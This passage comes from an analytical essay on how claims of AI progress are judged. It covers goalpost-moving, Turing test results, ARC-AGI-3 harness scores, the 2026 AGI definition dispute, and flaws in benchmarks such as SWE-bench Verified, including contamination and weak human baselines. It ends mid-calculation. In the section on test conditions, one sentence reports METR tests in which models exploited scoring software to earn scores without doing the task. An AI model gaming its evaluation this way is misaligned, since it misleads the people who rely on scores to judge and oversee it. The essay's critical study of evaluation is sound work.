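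In *The AI Effect*, the psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) tested a related idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the work began when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players and the two researchers noticed that people talking about it soon turned to what AI still couldn't do.

They listed 20 human attributes. Ten, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, are shared with AI. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed unique to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

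In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article about advances in AI or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In further experiments the researchers checked whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, and whether describing any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect. They also found that merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

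In their summary of the work, Santoro and Monin give the direction of the shift but not its size. An experiment with 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a reliable effect could still be small.

The result also differs from what McCorduck and Brooks described. The researchers had expected people who read about AI to rate logic and language as less essential, but those ratings didn't fall. People instead gave more weight to what machines lacked. They were also judging what it is to be human, not what it is to be intelligent, and one can think love essential to a human life without requiring an intelligent machine to feel it. The experiments took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so people may react differently now. The results are decent evidence that news about AI leads people to add requirements,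 but they don't show that people withdraw credit for the requirements machines have met.

### Three ways to revise a standard

People who complain about "moving the goalposts" often fail to distinguish between acts that should be judged differently. Someone may drop a test simply because a machine has passed it, and the complaint properly applies to this. Someone may also drop a test because the machine passed it by a narrow method that didn't need the ability the test was meant to measure. This is ordinary learning from evidence, and it explains most of the loss of interest in chess after Deep Blue. People can also lower the standard by changing the definition so that existing machines meet it. Stories about the AI effect seldom mention this, since the people who tell them mostly think that machines get too little credit, but a company that sells AI systems has an obvious motive for doing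 it.

Different reasons for changing a standard can sound alike once a machine has met it, because anyone can say that the old test never measured real intelligence or that the old definition was never reasonable. It helps to check whether people gave their reason for the test before a machine passed it, and whether the revision follows from that reason. Shannon easily passes this check for chess. He hoped that methods developed for chess would carry over to other problems, so a machine whose chess chips were useless for anything else would have disappointed him for reasons he had published 47 years earlier.

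The check has limits. An objection can be good even if people think of it only after seeing how a machine works. Also, the sceptics who dismiss a result are often not the people who proposed the test. Simon, who thought chess was close to the core of human intellect, and Dreyfus, who never did, could give opposite verdicts on a chess program without either changing his standard.

### The Turing test

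Alan Turing proposed his test in the same year as Shannon's paper. A human judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing's argument was partly about fairness. If people can't tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. He also valued the test's breadth, since a conversation can turn to "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

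Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The judge talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. Three of the four machines were large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

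Some versions of the models had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't claim to know much. The others had only a brief instruction to convince the judge and some background information, such as recent news. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific |
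|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with character | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The win rate would be 50% if judges couldn't tell the witnesses apart, but also if they weren't paying attention. The test included ELIZA to rule out inattention. Judges picked the real person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so most of them were trying and could spot a weak machine.

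The three-party Turing test is harder for a machine than talking to a judge alone, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person. In a two-party test reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took the older model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans only 67% of the time.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, whereas a perfect imitation of an ordinary person would win half, so it must have fit the judges' idea of a person better than real people do. That idea had little to do with intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Similarly, Shannon recounts that Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Maelzel Automaton, a chess "machine" with a man hidden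 inside, must have a human operator because it sometimes lost. Poe was right about the operator, but his argument was bad because a machine that always wins is harder to build than one that only sometimes wins.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and is at most indirect evidence of intelligence. They don't think GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. This argument is only partly convincing. If judges are wrong about how people write, a machine that writes the way they expect can seem more human than a real person, and GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half when it wasn't told to play a character. But the model also had to keep up a sensible conversation on any topic the judge chose, which no program could do when Turing proposed the test.

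The result barely made the news, according to Scientific American, which calls the Turing test the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use the test as an example of a benchmark that is easy to game through superficial cues and gullible judges.

Jones and Bergen trace the objection that judges are too easily fooled back to 1964, long before a machine passed the Turing test, so critics who held it all along have not changed their standard. Asking for a harder test also follows from Turing's own reasoning. He favoured the test because its questions could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and five minutes of small talk covers very few. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for judging correctly. But someone who thought in 2020 that passing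 would prove intelligence, and who now dismisses the result, needs a better reason for changing their mind than the fact that a machine has passed.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a useful case because their designer stated his theory of intelligence at the start. François Chollet, who introduced the first version in 2019, thinks skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew. Suppose two students reach the same level of Spanish, one in a month and the other in four years. They have the same skill, but on Chollet's theory the faster student has shown more intelligence, provided she didn't have a head start such as already speaking Italian.

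The puzzles rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting, so that earlier knowledge does not decide the result. Each version has drawn on what went wrong with the one before, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The competition scores in this table come from the same survey.

| Version | Task | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another | Below 20% until 2024; 55.5% in the 2024 competition |
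| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with puzzles that combine several rules | 3.0% in May 2025; 24.0% in the 2025 competition; 92.5% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore an unfamiliar game without instructions and work out how to win | 0.50% at launch in March 2026; 30.2% in July; 62.7% or 99.9% in September |

The competitions limit each entry's computing power, so their winning scores are lower than the best anyone could reach at the time. The launch figure for version 3 is also slightly uncertain. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% as the best score, while the 0.50% comes from the April revision of the paper by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

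A score on version 3 is not a share of puzzles solved. The Decoder explains that ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. Each completed level earns

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If the human needed 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Beating the human earns nothing extra, and later levels count for more. A system would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human, since 1 ÷ 1.26² is about 0.63. It would get the same score by matching the human on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failing all the others. The number alone doesn't distinguish these very different performances.

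Both scores from September 2026 belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game during a test and determines what it can remember. In the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and it scored 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its earlier reasoning between actions, and the software condenses the record when it gets long. Astra scored 99.9% in this harness, and the run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

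The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them can run in the Standard harness. The 99.9% score is closer to what the model can do with its maker's memory features. The gap seems to come mostly from memory, and a person who forgot everything but a page of notes after each move would also have trouble with an unfamiliar game. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

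Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this comparison too. With the same harness for both models, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

### Did ARC Prize move its own standard?

ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, without any that engineers had built into a system for the task. There was good evidence that engineers' work could raise a model's score. In tests with Duke University, described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that had a harness written for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

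In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was unfair to its model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Chollet replied that a harness is not allowed if someone made it for the benchmark or built in knowledge of its format. He said general settings that any customer can use are fair, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

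ARC Prize's decision follows from the reason it had already given, though it looks suspicious that a company with a poor score asked for different conditions and got them. Unlike the harness in the Duke tests, the memory setting contains no knowledge of the games, and the company sells it to everyone. Reporting both scores also preserved the comparison with earlier models. Chollet conceded that the change weakens the comparison between companies, since each may now use different settings.

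The dates also make the move from version 2 to version 3 look more defensible. ARC Prize previewed version 3 in July 2025, when the best systems were still doing badly on version 2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's January report, listed the abilities that the new version would require, including exploration, memory and finding out the goal. So the foundation did not invent the new requirements because machines had met the old ones. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds that even carefully made fixed puzzles can become open to overfitting, where developers train on material aimed at the benchmark and scores rise without a matching gain in general ability. This narrow-route objection follows directly from Chollet's theory, which discounts skill that comes from practice.

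A more awkward feature of the series is ARC Prize's policy that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The policy is public and the foundation has followed it consistently, so it passes the check. However, it applies Tesler's theorem to test design, guaranteeing that each new version will begin with low scores, whatever machines have learned to do. Such a series can show which abilities machines still lack, and it would be striking if designers one day couldn't find any more tasks of this kind. But low scores on a new version are weak evidence that machines in general are far from human ability, because the designers chose tasks that are hard for machines.

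High scores also need careful interpretation. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the score counts only actions that change the state of the game, not how much the model computes between moves or how much it practised in training, and Chollet's theory requires us to allow for prior practice. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task", and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He already held before Astra that benchmark success is not enough, so he had not moved his standard. The same response from someone who had promised to accept 99.9% as proof would have been a change of standard.

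### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with broad human-level ability, but people differ over what that requires. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that there is no exact threshold and no single decisive test. They also argue that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

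Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They say that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that nobody requires humans to reach the third.

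They think critics keep asking more of machines than of people. Several of their examples appear in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report with readers' comments on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. They answer the objection that a machine without a body can't be intelligent by saying that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also answer the objection that language models need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This directly contradicts Chollet, who thinks the difference between ten years and one is exactly what should be measured.

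Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, think that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard. They write that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable ability in unfamiliar situations, which success on known tests can't establish. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody took this as evidence of abstract reasoning.

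Their best evidence compares how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. This is a difference in behaviour, so Chen and colleagues would have to count it too. The economic evidence is weaker. An estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on how able it is, and the cited studies showing that AI can do few work tasks date from 2023.

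The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, rejects the idea that behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. In principle, a gigantic table listing a suitable reply to every possible message could hold any conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Shannon had imagined the same device for chess. Maudlin concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, so it isn't bias to draw different conclusions from the same words depending on whether they come from a human or a computer. His argument refutes the claim that intelligence is simply good behaviour. It is less effective against the claim that good behaviour is strong evidence of intelligence, because no such table could exist in practice, and a real system has to produce its answers some other way. The two sides disagree about whether that way resembles human thought closely enough, and whether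 it needs to.

So each side accuses the other of changing the standard, and the definitions in use show how both can believe it.

| Source | What AGI or intelligence requires | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, cited by Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Achieving goals in a broad range of environments | Success in varied and unfamiliar situations |
| Chollet | Acquiring new skills efficiently | Fast learning on tasks that nobody could prepare for |
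| Chen and colleagues | Doing almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Conversation, examinations and expert problem-solving |
| OpenAI's charter, quoted by Scientific American | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Results in real jobs |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a good case that reliability in new situations was part of the idea of general intelligence well before language models, so they didn't invent the requirement to exclude those models. But they go too far in calling theirs the original standard, because Scientific American dates the term "artificial general intelligence" to 1997, ten years before Legg and Hutter's definition. The older definitions also don't set a passing score, so critics can keep asking for more reliability without saying how much would be enough.

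Chen and colleagues used a definition of AGI that was already common, but they applied it in a way that made it easier to meet. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that they define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve controlling a body. They similarly set aside the ability to form one's own goals. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but together they remove much of what current systems do badly. The exclusions would be more convincing if Chen and colleagues had listed them before such systems existed.

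Companies have a financial interest in the answer. Scientific American describes an October 2025 agreement that gives Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must verify the declaration. If the panel goes by OpenAI's charter, neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the Turing test can show that OpenAI has reached AGI, because the charter defines AGI in terms of work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9% score and gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks.

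## What does a benchmark score tell us about a system?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The higher figure means that one system's code passed the tests for about four in five tasks. People usually quote such figures to support a broader claim, such as that AI has become better at software engineering.

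The broader claim about software engineering depends on several assumptions. The term needs a definite meaning, and the 500 tasks must be a fair sample of the work it covers. The answer key must be right, and the answers must not have appeared in the system's training data. The harness must give the system a fair chance without doing the work for it. Claiming that the system is as good as a person also requires a sound human baseline. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) identify similar weak points in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, but still regard scores as useful evidence for readers who know how testers obtained them.

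### The ability and the sample of tasks

Designers often don't settle what ability their benchmark is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. A search of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model" in the title or abstract found 2,189 matches. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those to choose the final set.

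Of these articles, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the articles therefore had a contested definition or none. These percentages are approximate because reviewers often disagreed. When a second reviewer read 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

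Some concepts, such as harmlessness, have no agreed definition, so a benchmark designer can only choose one and state it. The score can mislead when people cite it as a measure of something broader. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its makers also offered it as a way to study informal reasoning. But solving these problems takes reading and arithmetic as well as logic, so a model's wrong answer may not reflect a failure of logic.

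One can check what a benchmark measures by comparing it with other benchmarks. Two that measure the same ability should rank models in much the same order, and benchmarks for different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks for "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias often agreed poorly even with others for the same concept.

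BBQ, a test of social bias, shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading. In one item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a company that reports a better BBQ score may mainly have improved its model's reasoning.

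Desai and colleagues did not correct these comparisons for models' general ability. Tests of reasoning and knowledge may agree because newer and larger models are better at both, even if the tests measure different things. Height and vocabulary go together among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age. The finding about format is harder to explain this way. Benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, ranked models alike more reliably than benchmarks on the same subject did. Format had about twice the weight of subject (0.275 against 0.138) in predicting how well two rankings agreed.

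Even when a benchmark clearly defines the ability it measures, its tasks may be a poor sample of that ability. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the articles relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Benchmarks often use examination questions, which were chosen for people. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to its arithmetic with large numbers, which is harder for language models.

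Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two systems, A and B, attempt the same 500 tasks. A alone solves 30 of them and B alone solves 20, so A leads by two percentage points. If the systems were equally able, each of those 50 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. A lead of this size on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the leading system is better, even if the test has no other flaws.

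### SWE-bench Verified: the answer key and the training data

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. The system gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It gets credit only if the changed code passes two sets of tests that the system can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that everything else still works.

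OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In its later audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, all of which had passed the earlier review.

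In about 49 tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the description. For example, one set of tests requires a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair fails if it gives the function any other name. In about 26 tasks, the tests covered work outside the description. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check whether three faults have been repaired. The remaining seven or so tasks had various other problems.

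The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best system. The true ceiling is uncertain, because some of the flawed tasks are only very difficult and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. The 59.4% flaw rate shouldn't be applied to those 362, because o3 usually solved them, so their tests probably don't reject correct repairs. The tests could still accept incorrect repairs, which an audit of failures would miss.

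Such flawed tests make systems look worse than they are, while *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, makes them look better. The SWE-bench projects and their repairs are public. OpenAI suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen over the preceding six months.

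OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment beside it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of another repair from only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

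There is also evidence from outside the company. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models had to name the file containing a fault, given only a description of the problem. The models succeeded far more often on the benchmark's projects than on others, which is hard to explain without memorization.

The audit gives good reason to ignore small differences among high scores. A system that moves from 78% to 81% may be better at programming, or it may have memorized more of the answers or made luckier guesses about what the tests require. OpenAI concluded that recent gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement and stopped reporting the score.

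High-scoring systems may still be good at repairing software, despite the audit's findings. OpenAI found that models had memorized certain tasks but didn't estimate how many each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. A model that has seen the answer to a problem might also have been able to solve it without seeing the answer. The flawed tests don't explain why scores rose over the years, since the same tests were there all along. Contamination could explain part of the rise, but a system that solves four-fifths of the tasks is still probably much better at repairing software than one that solves a tenth.

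OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Software agents reviewed the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were confirmed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed them, five to a task, and confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

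The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. About 25% had other faults, most of which would make a correct repair fail. The best score was 80.3%, but no system could have scored above about 75% if those tasks were impossible. At least some systems must therefore have passed tasks that the engineers considered unfair, by guessing, inferring the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or remembering the answer. OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word.

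OpenAI ran both audits, and it has an interest in which tests the industry uses because it sells models that people compare on these benchmarks. The first audit examined tasks that a model had failed, so it mostly found faults that had hurt the model. However, OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, and it retracted its own advice within five months. The tasks are public, so outsiders can check the examples. It is well established that the flaws exist, but less certain exactly what share of the tasks have them.

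Keeping test questions private makes contamination less likely, but then outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, and that neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the o3 score had no chance to take the arrangement into account.

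### The conditions of the test

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. Smaller differences in setup also matter. GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator because they wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic, so a laboratory that runs GSM8K without one gives its model a harder test. Bean and colleagues suggest letting every model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring software would then evaluate.

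The wording of the prompt can also change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier study that had included worked examples in its prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, where 1 means the same order, but only 0.25 on four that required models to write their own answers in an exact format. The two studies had only three models in common, so swapping two models in one ranking could change the correlation a lot. Still, the gap is large enough to justify checking whether a model gave a wrong answer or just used the wrong format.

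Readers also need to know whether the model that earned the score is the one they can use. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitting that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the company used different models for different benchmarks. Even if each score was correct, the set could still mislead readers, because no single model had earned all of them. A system can also earn a score without doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban cite tests by the research organisation METR in which models exploited the scoring software.

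### Who is the human in a human baseline?

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers claimed that their speech recogniser had reached human parity, meaning that it made no more mistakes than people. The usual measure is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and the transcript gets three wrong, leaves out two and adds one, the rate is 6%.

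The recordings were telephone calls from a test set dating from 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates on Switchboard of 43% for a good system in 1995 and 8.0% for IBM's own in 2015, and cites about 4% for people. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tried to trace the 4% and found only a reference to a personal communication, so nobody could check the figure that the field had compared its machines with for years.

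The Microsoft team therefore measured human performance on the same recordings. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) repeated the measurement for IBM in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* and got a different result.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human baseline | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
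| IBM's three human transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |

Microsoft used professional transcribers from a company that already transcribed speech for it every week. The researchers included the test recordings in one week's batch without comment. One person wrote each transcript and a second corrected it. IBM's supplier chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work. They listened to the recordings three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech, and a senior colleague checked their transcripts. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and that IBM used the lowest of their error rates as its baseline.

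Both procedures are reasonable, but they measure different things. Microsoft measured ordinary commercial work, which is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to replace a transcription service. IBM measured something closer to the best that people can do. Using the best of three transcribers was a little unfair to the machine, since that person will look better than a typical transcriber. The three transcribers' average error rate was 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome.

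On Switchboard, whether a system transcribes speech better than people depends on which people it is compared with. IBM's system made fewer errors than one of three transcribers and more than the other two. Microsoft's system beat its baseline, a transcription service, by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words in a test of 21,400. Even if every word were an independent trial, the standard error of either rate would be about 0.16 points, so the lead was too small to show that the system was better. It was still fair to say that the two were about equally accurate.

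The claim about CallHome is much weaker. All three of IBM's transcribers easily beat both machines, even before anyone checked their work. Saon and colleagues attribute the gap between the two human baselines to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out words far more often. On Switchboard, 36 of the 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. The systems' performance therefore depended partly on having been trained on the same voices, a problem that better transcribers couldn't fix.

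Later comparisons raise the same difficulties. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised, so whether a model that scores 70% has passed them depends on which figure is used. Margondai and colleagues also discuss a medical system that reached 80% to 85.5% accuracy on 304 difficult published cases, where 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers had forbidden them to search the internet or consult colleagues, as a doctor with a baffling patient normally would. The comparison shows what the system can do on such cases, but little about how it compares with a doctor at work.

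Changing the time limit can reverse whether AI systems or humans score higher, which a single human baseline would not show. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the systems.

Researchers should therefore report who took part, how they were chosen, what help and how much time they had, and how much their scores varied. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. The Arabic speech study combined Microsoft's and IBM's procedures to try to improve on those used in the earlier dispute. Margondai and colleagues give the most weight to comparisons in which outsiders do the grading, the problems are new, or someone independent has audited the test. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's systems reached the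 silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. The comparison with human contestants was far fairer a year later, when one of its systems worked from the ordinary text within the human time limit. It earned an officially certified gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42, a modest gain over the previous year.

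### Do higher scores mean more useful work?

Fewer than 10% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, comes closer to doing so than most benchmarks. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. If tests like this measure something that examinations don't, the two kinds of test should rank models differently.

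Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, form a group of their own. The main analysis covers 96 entries from a public leaderboard from July 2026, each a model at a particular effort setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, including GDPval, and the others test such things as academic knowledge and scientific coding. Zhu used each model's average score on 11 benchmarks to predict its score on the twelfth. For the economic benchmarks, this explained 77% of the variation between models. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, the four didn't form a separate group.

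Summarizing each model with three numbers instead of one raised the share to 81%. It also improved the predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to work. Part of the agreement comes from newer models being better at everything, since release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main common factor. The average also included the other economic benchmarks, which may have made the prediction easier.

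If GDPval measures professional work well, the 77% suggests that examinations are a better guide to usefulness than their critics think. If it doesn't, GDPval is largely another examination. Zhu can't determine which is true because the data contain no measure of work outside the leaderboard.

Results from actual programming suggest caution in interpreting benchmark scores. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

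A large gain in one step of a job can easily produce a small gain in the whole. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) and changes nothing else,

new time per release = 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

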